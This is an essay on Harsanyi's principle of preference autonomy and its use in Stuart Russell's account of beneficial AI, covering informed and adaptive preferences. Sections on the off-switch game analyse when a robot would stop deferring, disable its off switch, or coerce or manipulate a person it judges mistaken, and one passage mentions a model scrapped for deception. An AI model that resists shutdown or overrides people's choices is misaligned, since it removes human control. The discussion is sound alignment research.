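# Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy in Stuart Russell's account of beneficial AI

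## What Harsanyi's principle says

Preference autonomy is John Harsanyi's principle that the final test of what is good or bad for a person is that person's "own wants and his own preferences." Harsanyi, a Hungarian-born economist who shared the 1994 Nobel prize in economics for his work on game theory, set it out in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977), an essay that Amartya Sen and Bernard Williams reprinted in their 1982 collection *Utilitarianism and beyond*. He offered the principle as moral philosophy, and his argument does not involve machines. The computer scientist Stuart Russell later adopted it in arguing that AI should serve what people want.

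Harsanyi's 1992 working paper *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* gives the example of Peter, a gifted young man who could become a good mathematician or a good historian. Peter has an outstanding talent for abstract reasoning, but he is more drawn to the human past and chooses history. Harsanyi allows that an observer who thinks this a mistake could be right, since Peter may have overrated his ability as a historian, may lose interest, or may have misread the job market. But the observer cannot sensibly say that Peter chose badly because mathematics is the more valuable subject. If Peter has no wish to choose his career by that ranking, it has no bearing on what is good for him.

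Much of the principle's appeal comes from its resistance to paternalism, which means overriding or steering a person's choice for that person's own good. Even a critic, Álvaro de Vita, attributes the principle's power to this resistance in *Individual preferences and social justice*. But strictly speaking, the principle does not forbid paternalism. It gives the standard for judging Peter's choice, and a further argument is needed to settle who, if anyone, may act on that judgement.

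### Preferences, utility and the social sum

A preference ranks one thing above another, whereas a desire is a pull towards a single thing. Harsanyi illustrates the difference with Jack, a heavy smoker who decides after much soul-searching to quit but keeps smoking. Jack's desire to smoke may feel stronger than his desire to stop, and he acts on it. But he still prefers to quit, as he shows by seeking medical help.

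Utility is a number that represents a person's preferences. Harsanyi uses choices under risk to measure how strong those preferences are, as well as how they rank. Suppose Mr X pays $5 for a lottery ticket with one chance in 1,000 of winning $1,000. The prize is only 200 times the ticket price, so the bet is a poor one in money terms. If X is choosing rationally, winning must matter to him at least 1,000 times as much as losing $5, perhaps because he badly needs a deposit for a car. Utilities are meant to measure how much things matter to X, and his gambling is only evidence of that.

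Preference utilitarianism is the view that the right policy does most to satisfy people's preferences, added up across everyone affected. Harsanyi reaches it through a thought experiment. Imagine choosing between two social systems with an equal chance of landing in any of the *n* positions in either one. If U₁ is the utility of the person in the first position, U₂ that of the person in the second, and so on, a rational chooser will pick the system with the higher expected utility:

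W = (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n

That is the average utility in the society, and for a population of fixed size, the policy with the highest average also has the highest total. Each U has to reflect the tastes of the person in that position, so the chooser must imagine being that person, with their upbringing and values.

Harsanyi also derived the formula from axioms. This derivation assumes that every individual has consistent preferences under risk, that the person making the moral judgement does too, and that this judge favours any option which somebody prefers and nobody opposes. The judge must then maximise a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, and equal treatment makes the weights equal. Neither derivation determines which of a person's wants should count in U. Preference autonomy concerns that question, but Harsanyi first rejected two older answers to it.

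### Why not pleasure, or the higher states of mind

The nineteenth-century utilitarians were hedonists, who measured welfare by pleasure and pain. Harsanyi thought their psychology was obsolete. Someone who gives a friend a present mainly wants the friend to be pleased, and someone trying to solve a problem or win a game may care more about the result than about the pleasure it brings. He argued that a moral theory should not assume that people want only pleasure.

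A hedonist can grant that people pursue jobs and victories for their own sake and still hold that only the resulting pleasure does them any good. Harsanyi's 1992 paper gives a better argument, that people want real love and real success and would not settle for an illusion that felt exactly the same. Harsanyi also cites Sigmund Freud, who refused strong painkillers during his last illness because he would rather think in torment than lose the ability to think clearly. A strict hedonist has to call that a bad choice for Freud. De Vita, who rejects Harsanyi's theory overall, concedes that this case shows the theory's strength.

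The other rival was the ideal utilitarianism of the philosopher G. E. Moore, who measured welfare by "mental states of intrinsic worth", such as those involved in science, the appreciation of art and friendship. Harsanyi replied that people clearly do not live only for such states, and he saw no way to prove that they should. Moore held that a special "nonnatural" quality distinguished the worthy states, which Harsanyi considered old-fashioned metaphysics with no evidence behind it.

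Harsanyi's argument against Moore is mostly about the burden of proof. In 1977 he treats preference autonomy more or less as a premise and recommends preference utilitarianism as the only kind of utilitarianism that fits it. He defends the premise on two grounds in a note to the 1992 paper. First, asking a competent adult to live by other people's values would be a morally unacceptable imposition. Second, nobody has rational grounds for defining another person's interests by values that person does not share, and Harsanyi finds it hard even to imagine what form an argument for doing so would take. A believer in objective goods will think the second ground begs the question, but the first ground does not depend on the second.

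### Irrational wants

Harsanyi thought any sensible theory had to allow for the fact that people sometimes want things that are bad for them. He could not explain this by appealing to pleasure or intrinsic worth, so he said that in such cases what a person is trying to get conflicts with their own preferences at some deeper level.

Harsanyi distinguishes a person's manifest preferences from their true preferences. Manifest preferences are those the person's behaviour reveals, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless logic or strong emotion. True preferences are those the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Harsanyi holds that what is good for a person depends on their true preferences.

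In his later example, Ron has a bad case of pneumonia. Medicine A is the best treatment and medicine B would do nothing for him, but Ron believes B is better, so he asks for B and refuses A. His manifest preference for B comes from a wish to recover and a false belief about which drug will help him do so. If he had the same wish but knew the facts about the drugs, he would prefer A. So A is better for Ron entirely by his own standard. Freud's refusal of painkillers still stands, because it rested on no mistake about what they would do, and more information would not have changed it.

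None of this permits a doctor to inject Ron with A against his will. Harsanyi treated coercion separately. He called coercing people for their own good positive paternalism, and thought it justified in a democratic society only if they would otherwise do themselves "utterly intolerable damage" or seriously harm bystanders. He distinguished this from declining to help, which he called negative paternalism. For example, people may refuse to buy an alcoholic another drink, but they may not forcibly stop him from drinking. Telling Ron the truth about the two drugs does not override any of his preferences.

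The 1977 essay does give some weight to choice itself, separately from preference autonomy. Harsanyi worried that utilitarianism would regulate every spare hour, so he added a "procedural utility", V, for having a free choice among activities. An action that produces less social utility than the best one is still permissible if the shortfall is no larger than V. On this account, a large enough gain in social utility can outweigh freedom of choice.

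### Antisocial wants

Harsanyi's second qualification leaves preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice out of the social sum, even if they would survive any amount of information and calm reflection. He argued that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards other people, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person can oblige anybody to help him hurt another out of spite.

If a sadist is well informed and perfectly calm, the principle of preference autonomy implies that getting what he wants is good for him, and Harsanyi accepts that such a want may be a "true" preference in his sense. Excluding that preference from the sum of utilities affects only what other people owe the sadist, whereas correcting Ron's belief about medicine changes the conclusion about what is good for Ron. This distinction also answers an objection that Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed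 Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, reports from other philosophers, that moral considerations have no place in an account of what is good for a person. Harsanyi's theory introduces them only afterwards, when the utilities are summed.

It is harder to say which preferences count as antisocial. Sen and Williams, in their introduction to the 1982 volume, point out that the term cannot cover every want whose satisfaction frustrates someone else, since that would also exclude the wants involved in ordinary competition. Nor can it cover every want directed against other people's wants, since Harsanyi's own objection to envy is one of those. They also raise the mathematical difficulty that utility numbers come from a person's whole, consistent set of preferences, and the preferences left after the malicious ones are removed may not be consistent enough to yield numbers. Harsanyi admitted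 that he had no satisfactory theory of which interests are legitimate.

By 1992 Harsanyi was leaving all "external" preferences, meaning preferences about what other people get, out of the social sum, including benevolent ones. Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, gives a reason for this with an example. Two people have welfare levels of 2 and 7 under one policy, and 6 and 2 under another, so the first policy has the higher total, 9 against 8. If the second person cares about the first, and her preferences give his welfare half the weight of her own, then the totals for preference satisfaction are 10 and 11. The second policy now ranks higher, but only because his welfare is counted one and a half times and hers once. Ng would leave such pure concern out of the sum but keep any joy or grief that one person actually feels over another's fate, which he thinks Harsanyi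 was wrong to exclude.

### Deep desires with mistaken origins

Ron is an easy case because his mistake is about means. In *On Preferences and Promises* (1985), a reply to a later essay in which Harsanyi restated the idea of true preferences, Donald Regan asked how far such corrections should go. Jones wants to go to Chicago to see his friend Brown, not knowing that Brown has moved to Los Angeles. Everyone can agree that the trip is misguided. A harder case is an adult who longs for artistic achievement because, as a child, she misunderstood how to please her parents. She no longer wants it as a means to anything, so it is less clear whether her desire is misguided too.

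Regan argued that if Harsanyi would correct only preferences like Jones's, his theory is much less ambitious than it looks, and ultimate preferences must be satisfied however much they rest on ignorance. If he would also correct the artist's longing, he must explain how it benefits her to satisfy hypothetical ultimate preferences instead of the ones she has. One could answer that she will be happier once she has thought her desires through. That may be false, since her new desires may be harder to satisfy. It also makes happiness the test, and philosophers turned to preferences because they were dissatisfied with that test. Regan thought such reflection desirable, even morally required, but argued that a preference theorist cannot explain why.

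Sen and Williams had raised a related worry. If people never come to want what it would be rational for them to want, the "correct" policy may leave them permanently dissatisfied. That outcome is far from the simple idea that it makes sense to give people what they want.

Harsanyi's 1992 paper partly answers Regan, who had asked whether Harsanyi agreed with the philosopher Richard Brandt. Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", which meant repeatedly and vividly confronting the desire with the facts. Harsanyi rejected this test because a drug addict's craving might survive any such therapy, and he saw no reason why that should outweigh the addict's own considered judgement that he would be better off without the drug. Harsanyi also thought it normal for a means to become an end, as when an engineering student takes up mathematics as a tool and comes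 to love it for its own sake. Harsanyi called this transmutation and thought it often enriches people's lives, though it can also lead them to centre their lives on making money, against their own deeper preferences.

On this view, the history of the artist's desire does not disqualify it, provided she would still prefer the artistic life if she knew how the desire arose and what she would lose by pursuing it. Regan's worry remains only if she would not. Correcting Ron's belief serves the wish to recover that he has had all along, but correcting the artist's ultimate desire serves no want she actually has, unless she also wants not to live by an old misunderstanding.

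### Informed and genuine preferences

In the 1992 paper, which became a journal article of the same title (1996), Harsanyi renamed true preferences "informed preferences", because the definition really corrected for lack of information. They are the preferences a person would have if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it. He also replaced the requirement of a calm state of mind with a requirement that preferences be genuine and not "spurious". This excludes the compulsions of someone who washes his hands dozens of times a day, and tastes that people talk themselves into for the sake of fashion.

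Harsanyi limited how far information can change a person's preferences. Someone who dislikes caviar but might love it after training his palate has an informed preference for eating it with a trained palate, but none for eating it now, with an untrained one. Differences in preference that come from temperament, experience and social influence also remain, since they are not errors of fact. The definition therefore does little about adaptive preferences, which people form by coming to want only what seems attainable.

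The new name can be confusing because current usage differs. Fumagalli reserves "informed" for theories that require accurate but incomplete information, and classes Harsanyi's 1977 definition as an "ideal" theory, a type he considers untenable. One standard objection to ideal theories is that a fully informed version of a person would be so different from the actual person that her wishes might have no bearing on the actual person's good. The objection also applies to the 1992 definition, which still requires all the relevant information.

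The revision leaves the original principle intact as a statement of what makes something good for a person, and the note on its moral and epistemological grounds makes the case for it stronger than it was in 1977. Ng objects that Harsanyi's reasoning leads back to happiness as the real standard. He asks why curing the compulsive hand-washer is good while simply denying him water is bad, and answers that the two affect his happiness differently. But Harsanyi can explain the difference just as well by saying that the man would, on reflection, prefer to lose the compulsion and would not prefer to keep it and go without water.

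The principle does give weaker protection against other people's judgement. Harsanyi concedes that an observer working out someone's informed preferences has to rely on the observer's own best information, which may be wrong. The person concerned uses the same beliefs to form his preferences and to check them, so his actual and informed preferences look the same to him, and only an observer can see a gap between them. De Vita warned of a similar danger in the 1977 version, that policy-makers would start from the outcome they favour and then announce that it matches what people truly prefer.

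Harsanyi also lets the observer draw on what other knowledgeable people want. If most of them value something highly and one person shows no interest in it, it is reasonable to assume that he would value it too if he knew more, unless some special disability keeps him from enjoying it. Harsanyi takes from John Rawls the example of a man who spends all his time counting blades of grass, and says that the more pointless a preference looks, the more likely it is to result from a psychological disturbance. The 1977 definition was based on facts, logic and state of mind, and did not include how odd a preference looks to someone else.

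## Why Russell wants machines to follow preferences

Stuart Russell came to Harsanyi's principle through an engineering problem. Most AI research has followed what he calls the standard model, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he imagines a household robot looking after hungry children. The refrigerator is empty, so the robot cooks the family cat, because its objective includes the cat's nutritional value but not the family's affection for it. People can switch off a weak machine and correct its objective, but a much more capable machine would have reason to stop them, since it cannot achieve its objective once it is off.

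Russell's alternative drops the fixed objective. On page 173 he sets out three principles, which he means as a guide for researchers and not as laws for machines to obey:

1. A machine's sole objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

In Russell's formal model, which he calls an assistance game, a machine tries to satisfy a human's preferences without knowing what they are. A machine built this way would value its own survival only as a means of helping people.

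### Choosing between two lives

Russell uses "preference" in a very broad sense. Suppose someone could watch two films, each showing a future life she might lead in enough detail to amount to a virtual experience. She could then say which life she preferred, or that she was indifferent. Preferences in this sense cover everything she might care about, however far in the future.

Ordinary choices are much less informative. Russell's example is Alice, who is about to leave school and must choose between "librarian" and "coal miner". She hesitates, partly because she doesn't know how she would feel about coal dust or how long the local mine will last. Russell concludes that choices between such brief descriptions are only indirect evidence of her preferences (p. 236).

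The films test largely matches Harsanyi's idea of true preferences, since the films would give Alice the information she lacks. But Harsanyi also required careful reasoning and a calm mind, and Alice could watch both films and still judge them carelessly or in a panic. Russell treats those failings separately, as errors that keep a person's choices from reflecting her preferences.

### What Russell takes from Harsanyi

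Russell adopts Harsanyi's principle on page 220, just after describing Moore's ideal utilitarianism. He sees no need for philosophers, and even less for AI researchers, to stipulate what people should value, because people can decide that for themselves. He then quotes the principle of preference autonomy and concludes that AI researchers should not be "in the business of deciding what human preferences should be". Like Harsanyi, he would set aside the preferences of sadists.

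Critics often ask Russell whose values he would put into machines, and he answers that he would not put in any. A machine would instead learn a separate model of each person's preferences. That would require billions of models, and he points out that Facebook already kept more than two billion individual profiles. The magazine editor Nathan Gardels objected that humanity shares no single conception of the good life. Russell replied, as Gardels recounts in *Human-Compatible AI*, that a machine maximising everyone's summed utilities would reflect this variety automatically. If an action affected only Chinese people or only Americans, the machine would follow that group's preferences. Where preferences conflict, somebody has to make trade-offs, whether or not a machine is involved.

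Russell added that if a person's religion required killing someone, the victim's right to life would win "every time". Adding up utilities cannot guarantee that, because the preferences of enough fervent believers could outweigh those of one victim. He seems to be relying on a right that preference autonomy does not supply.

Russell also uses the principle to argue against nudges, which arrange a choice so that people tend to choose "better" without losing any options. For example, an employer might set up a pension scheme so that more staff save for retirement. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defend nudges as a way to make lives "longer, healthier, and better". On page 244, Russell objects that each nudge assumes a particular definition of a better life, which seems to him to go against preference autonomy. He would prefer aids that show people the long-term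 consequences of their decisions and help them act on the preferences they already have.

This objection is a good one for an employee who knows all the facts and would still rather spend the money now. It is weaker for one who prefers to save but never gets round to the paperwork, since the nudge helps her do what she already wants.

### Three separate claims

Russell's case for deferential machines combines three claims:

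- A person's preferences determine what is good for her.
- Her choices are good evidence of her preferences.
- A machine should therefore defer to her choices.

Harsanyi's principle is only about what is good for a person. His example of Ron, who asks for the wrong medicine, shows how far he thought people's choices could differ from their true preferences. Harsanyi had to give separate reasons for not treating Ron by force.

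Russell assumes only that people's choices bear some relation to their preferences, "possibly very complicated". When the Go champion Lee Sedol made a losing move against the program AlphaGo, he did not reveal a preference for losing. A machine that watches an official take bribes to pay for his children's education should likewise learn that he cares about their education, without learning to take bribes itself.

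People also behave differently when they know a machine is learning from them. In one of Russell's assistance games, Harriet values paperclips at 45 cents and staples at 55 cents. Alone, she would make two staples, worth $1.10. With the robot Robbie watching, she makes one of each, worth $1.00, to signal that she values them almost equally. Robbie then correctly makes 50 of each, worth $50 to her, rather than 90 staples, worth $49.50. An observer who ignored this signal would wrongly conclude that she preferred one of each to two staples.

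None of this yet gives a machine a reason to defer. Russell gets that reason from the machine's uncertainty.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, modelled the problem as a game between a human and a robot. His book gives a version with numbers. Robbie, the robot, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Harriet. The booking is worth u to her, allowing for the price, and Robbie treats every value of u from −40 to +60 as equally likely. It can book at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or explain the plan and wait for Harriet to either permit it or switch Robbie off.

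Booking at once is worth the average of u, which is 10. If Harriet never makes a mistake, she permits the booking exactly when u is positive. That has a probability of 60%, and the average value of u in those cases is 30. So waiting is worth

0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18

The gain of 8 comes from avoiding the bad bookings, which have a probability of 40% and an average value of −20.

Now suppose Harriet gives the wrong answer with probability q, whether the booking is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

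0.6 × 30 × (1 − q) + 0.4 × (−20) × q = 18 − 26q

This is more than 10 only if q is below 8/26, or about 0.31. At q = 0.5, her answer is no better than a coin toss, and waiting is worth 5, half as much as booking at once. Russell also accounts for the burden of interrupting her. In this example, if that burden is greater than 8, Robbie should not consult her even if she is infallible.

A fixed error rate is crude, because people tend to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore let the probability that Harriet permits an action rise smoothly with its value:

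π(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u/β))

A larger β means a less reliable Harriet. If Robbie's beliefs about u follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring is

Δ = σ² E[π′(u)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′(u) is the rate at which her permission becomes more likely as u rises, E is the average over Robbie's beliefs, and C is the event that she overrules Robbie's best guess. The term with σ² is larger when Robbie is less certain and when her answers track the value of the action more closely. The term subtracted from it is the value her interventions would lose if they were random.

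In one example, a self-driving car takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the child an off switch, because it has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error, because a normal distribution for the beliefs and a smooth curve for the errors are often unrealistic. The robot's best choice depends on only five statistics.

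### When the machine is certain

The gain from deferring also disappears once Robbie is certain that Harriet approves. Suppose Robbie knows that u lies somewhere between 0 and 60. Booking is worth 30 and waiting is worth 30 × (1 − q), so waiting is worth the same as booking if Harriet never errs and less if she sometimes does. Robbie may still be very unsure how much she will like the hotel, but it has a reason to ask only if she might not want the booking at all.

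Even if Robbie knew Harriet's tastes perfectly, it might still be uncertain of u. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the human may know a crucial fact about the world that the robot doesn't. For example, Harriet might have heard that the hotel has flooded.

Russell argues that as Robbie learns more about Harriet, its growing certainty about her preferences is harmless if its initial beliefs gave her actual preferences some probability, however small, because it will also be right. Otherwise, Robbie may become certain of something false. For example, if Harriet values paperclips at 12 cents and Robbie has ruled out anything below 25, it will eventually settle on 25 and stop consulting her. Russell proposes that machines never rule out any possible preference, including concerns that no designer has thought of. In 2019 he knew of no working machine that could do this.

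Designers cannot solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is less useful when it is more uncertain than its evidence warrants, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. In their model, the off switch is the robot's only source of information about u. They note that if there were another source, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. Harriet's choice matters in this model only as evidence of her preferences.

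### Kahneman's two selves

On pages 238 to 240 Russell considers whether a person has a single set of preferences to learn. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished an experiencing self, which feels each moment, from a remembering self, which makes the decisions. In one trial of his experiment, people held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same and then endured 30 more seconds at 15°C, which was still unpleasant. The great majority chose to repeat the longer trial. Kahneman attributed this to people remembering the worst and last moments of an experience and largely neglecting how long it lasted.

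Russell replies that people need not rank experiences by adding up the value of each moment. Harriet might prefer five moments worth 0, 0, 40, 0 and 0 to five moments worth 10 each, even though the first set totals 40 and the second 50. If she has tried Pepsi and Coke and strongly prefers Pepsi, it would be absurd to make her drink Coke because secret readings of her pleasure were higher for Coke. Memories also have their own value. The memory of a wedding day, for example, can sustain someone through years of drudgery. Kahneman called the choice of the longer trial a mistake, but he also thought that no theory of well-being could ignore what people want.

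Russell's reply is an argument against measuring welfare by the sum of momentary feelings, an idea Harsanyi had already rejected. It does not establish what the people in the experiment preferred, and few of them can have treasured the memory of the cold water. Their choice was a mistake like Ron's if they would have switched on learning that the longer trial was the shorter one plus 30 more unpleasant seconds, but there is less reason to call it a mistake if they would still have chosen the longer trial. In both cases a person could have one true preference, so the experiment mainly shows that choices can be poor evidence of what people prefer.

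The films test is more vulnerable because anyone who has watched two whole lives must compare them from memory and, if Kahneman is right, will give too much weight to how each one ends.

### The refused treatment

In *Humanity Compatible*, Ava Thomas Wright (2023) objects to Russell's model on Kantian grounds. She imagines refusing a medical treatment because she fears the pain, although she knows the treatment would serve her overall good. A machine that satisfies preferences might infer that she "really" wants the treatment and then force or manipulate her into having it. If she strongly preferred not to be manipulated, the machine would at best treat her like a child who will not take her medicine. Wright wants a machine that respects her will first and only then helps her overcome her fear. Like Kant, she holds that people can act for moral reasons as well as to get what they want, and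 that this capacity is the basis of their rights.

Wright thinks the economic view of choice behind Russell's model can explain her refusal only as a mistake that better information would correct. But Russell also allows that fear, anger and weak self-control can make people act against their own preferences, as when Harriet slaps a child and regrets it at once. This makes Wright's worry more serious, because if fear explains the refusal, the machine has grounds to treat it as an error and give it little weight as evidence.

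Wright's example also stipulates that the treatment is good for the patient, while Russell's machines start out uncertain but may not stay that way. On page 237 Russell suggests that Robbie might detect a genetic predisposition to hate durian, a strong-smelling fruit, and so know Harriet's taste better than she does before she tries it. He imagines Robbie tactfully telling her such things. But in the off-switch game, a machine that knows this much no longer has a reason to defer.

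Suppose a machine is certain that a treatment is worth 30 to a patient who has refused it. Respecting her refusal is worth 0, while overriding it is worth 30 − d, where d is how much she minds the interference. A machine that only maximises the satisfaction of her preferences will respect the refusal only if d is greater than 30.

Russell's best answer is his example of Harriet climbing Everest. Robbie should not carry her to the top, because she wants the challenge as well as the view. Russell adds that Robbie might have to accept her "right" to run a real risk of death. Most patients care a lot about controlling what happens to their bodies, so d will often be large. But on this account, a patient who cares less about control has less protection, and Wright thinks that a person's will should not depend on such a calculation.

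Harsanyi could protect the patient with his separate rule against coercion. Russell's three principles include no such rule, and he distrusts rules of this kind. He warns that a machine forbidden to disable its off switch might surround the switch with piranhas. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) instead adds to the assistance game a shutdown command that works as an emergency stop. The command's utility does not depend on the task, so the machine could have reason to obey even when it was sure the task was going well. That would protect a person's power to stop the machine, but would not by itself settle whether the machine should respect her other choices.

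### Russell's later statements

Russell has kept the main argument since 2019, though his wording has changed. His chapter *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* repeats the three principles. In *If We Succeed* (2022) he describes preferences as being "among lotteries over complete futures", which extends the films test to risky choices like the ones Harsanyi used to measure utility. He also specifies that evidence from behaviour includes inaction, commands, requests and social structures as well as choices.

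In the same essay, Russell states that a robot uncertain about a person's preferences never has an incentive to stop her switching it off. This is too strong, because in the hotel example the robot has an incentive not to defer to her once q, the probability that she makes the wrong decision, exceeds 0.31. Russell later lists human irrationality among the open problems, as well as which version of a person to help if her preferences change over time.

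In a 2024 talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell said that machines should act in people's "interests" while remaining uncertain what those interests are. He later spoke of preferences in the talk and did not announce a change of view, though "interests" could suggest a different standard of welfare. He also reported progress on a machine that works out what a *Minecraft* player is trying to build and helps with it. He thought such systems were still some way from replacing products like ChatGPT.

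Russell returned to the subject in October 2026, after OpenAI scrapped a planned model that had proved deceptive in tests. In an interview for The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, he regretted introducing the language of alignment in 2014. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian-language report on the interview, he thinks it has led people to aim for machines that know exactly what we want, which he considers unattainable. This fits his earlier view that a machine should remain uncertain about human preferences. But a machine that is generally uncertain may not always defer, since Robbie could be unsure about most of what Harriet wants and still be certain that she would hate durian.

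## Preferences shaped by deprivation

Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, used the fable of the fox and the grapes to argue against utilitarianism in *Sour grapes*, an essay in the same 1982 collection as Harsanyi's. In the fable, a fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If only the fox's preferences count, nobody harms him by keeping the grapes from him, because he no longer wants them. But he stopped wanting them only because he was convinced he would never get them. Elster concluded that the fox's preferences can hardly justify leaving him without grapes.

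Elster called preferences shaped by deprivation "adaptive". Wanting many things one cannot have is painful, and people often relieve the pain by ceasing to want them. They do not decide to do this and may not notice it.

### Adaptation, learning and self-discipline

Not every change of preference that follows a change of circumstances is adaptive. Suppose a farm labourer who prefers the country moves to a city and comes to prefer city life. Moving back will not by itself restore his old preference if he changed his mind by learning what city life is like, but it will if he simply grows used to wherever he lives. Elster treated this reversibility as a useful sign of adaptation, not as its definition, since addictions can be hard to reverse too. He thought the preferences of someone who has tried both lives should carry more weight.

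People can also reduce their desires on purpose. A Stoic who notices his frustration and trains himself to want less is acting on a desire about his own desires, and Elster counted the result as compatible with freedom. He thought that people who plan the change tend to cultivate an appreciation of what they have, while people who adapt without meaning to tend to disparage what they cannot have and often end up wanting even less than they could get.

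Elster admitted he could not define an autonomous want, but he tentatively proposed a test. When a person's options shrink, she may stop caring about differences between the options she has lost, but her firm preferences should not reverse. For example, a free man might rank being free above being a prisoner in a concentration camp, and being a prisoner above being a guard. If, once inside the camp, he would rather be a guard than a free man, something other than his own judgement has probably changed his ranking.

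His main example was the Industrial Revolution. Suppose total utility in three societies depends as follows on whose preferences are used (the numbers are only an illustration):

| | Before industry | Early industry | Later, richer industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged by the old preferences | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Judged by the new preferences | 3 | 7 | 9 |

In Elster's example, people's satisfaction falls from 10 to 7 when industry gives them new wants. They would not go back, because with their new wants the old life would give them only 3. A utilitarian who adds up utilities, as Harsanyi does, has to count the change as a loss. Elster disagreed because people had stopped fitting their wants to their poverty, and he held that a gain in autonomy can sometimes outweigh a loss of satisfaction. He conceded that some of the frustration may have come from unrealistic hopes of getting ahead, which a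 utilitarian could discount as error, and he saw no simple way to separate it from the frustration of wanting more.

### Contentment with very little

Sen and Williams suggested in their introduction to the collection that something can be valuable even if nobody desires it, because a person living under severe oppression may lack the courage to desire freedom or the experience to think of it.

In *Women and Human Development*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes severely malnourished women she met in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India, whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger about their conditions and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor from the local government. Another woman, Jayamma, worked at a brick kiln that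 paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. She did not protest, because she thought this was how things were and always would be. Nussbaum objects that a policy based on existing preferences would have to leave the village without clean water and Jayamma's wages unchanged.

De Vita explicitly makes the same objection to Harsanyi's principle. He imagines a boy in Northeastern Brazil who cannot attend school because he has to work. The boy and his parents may well rank more income above schooling. Policymakers who served those preferences would try to raise his income without asking what would have to change for education to matter to the family. De Vita adds that people's attitudes to goods such as clean water and medical care depend partly on whether the state already supplies them. If so, it is circular to use those attitudes to justify the present supply.

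Adaptation can also reduce a person's share of resources. Suppose $10 would add 2 units of utility for a woman who has learned to expect little and 5 for a man with expensive tastes. Maximising total utility means giving the money to the man, even if the woman expects little only because she has always been poor.

### What a machine could learn from her choices

A machine that learned preferences from behaviour would have to learn from choices like these. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, warns in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that such a machine could act on data that reflects "entrenched discrimination". He cites Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities and little hope accept deprivation more easily than people who grew up in better circumstances.

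Careful inference can solve part of this problem. The boy in Brazil chooses between working and going to school without the income. A machine can infer from his choice how he ranks those two options, but not how he would rank a third, going to school with his family's income secure. It would be wrong to conclude that he simply prefers work to school, but Russell's machines are supposed to take circumstances into account, as they would with the official who takes bribes to pay school fees.

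David Enoch's *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (2020) explains why this kind of choice need not involve adaptation. A teenager would most like to be a composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer, but she finds that she lacks the talent to compose and takes up philosophy. Her preference for philosophy over law has not changed, so there is nothing suspicious about it. Her preferences have adapted only if she now believes that she would choose philosophy even if she could be a great composer. She would enrol in the same course either way, so an observer who sees only her enrolment cannot tell whether her preferences have adapted.

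The problem is harder when deprivation has reduced what a person wants. If one of Russell's machines asked Jayamma about her wages, she might sincerely answer that they are fine. What the machine should do next depends on how its designers have defined her utility. If utility means her present preferences, her answer is accurate and the machine would accept her deprivation. If it means what she would want under better conditions, her answer is unreliable, like Harriet's when she often makes mistakes about hotel bookings. In the off-switch game, a robot has reason to stop deferring to a person who is unreliable enough, so the machine would then have grounds for overruling Jayamma.

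Russell's films test avoids some of this, because the films can show a person lives that she cannot actually have. Jayamma could watch a life in which the kiln paid her a man's wage, and the boy could watch one in which he went to school and still ate. The films would also show people what they don't know, such as what it is like to be well nourished. If Jayamma had stopped wanting something only because it seemed impossible, seeing it as a real alternative might make her want it again.

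But she would still judge the films by her present standards. Nussbaum describes another woman, Vasanti, who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. She found the abuse painful and bad, but seems to have regarded it as part of a woman's lot. Someone with that view could watch a film of an independent life, understand every scene and still think the life was not for her.

The films might also change the viewer. Nussbaum quotes Lila Datania, a vegetable vendor who made videos with SEWA, an organisation of self-employed women in India. Datania said that poor women who watched women like themselves doing something new gained the confidence to try it. They learned some facts from the videos, but they also came to think more highly of themselves. Nussbaum points out that violent pornography can teach women to think less of themselves, and that most people would call only the change produced by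 the SEWA videos a correction. She argues that this judgment relies on the view that self-respect and economic independence are good. If Russell's films had effects like these, he would need a similar view to decide which viewers' verdicts to trust.

His chapter on human preferences discusses preference change but does not take up this objection in these terms.

### How much true preferences can repair

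Harsanyi's theory handles the case of the women in Andhra Pradesh well. They wanted to be healthy but did not know how unhealthy they were, and they asked for clean water once they learned. Their mistake was like that of Ron, who asked for the wrong medicine. They were also happy with the improvements and, Nussbaum says, would not choose to return to their old way of life. By Elster's test, the change in their attitudes looks like learning, since it is hard to believe they would become content with dirty water again just because the clean supply failed.

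Harsanyi could answer Elster's industrial example in the same way. If people before industrialisation would have preferred the new life had they known what it was like, the 10 in the table measures the wrong preferences. This answer works only to the extent that ignorance explains their contentment.

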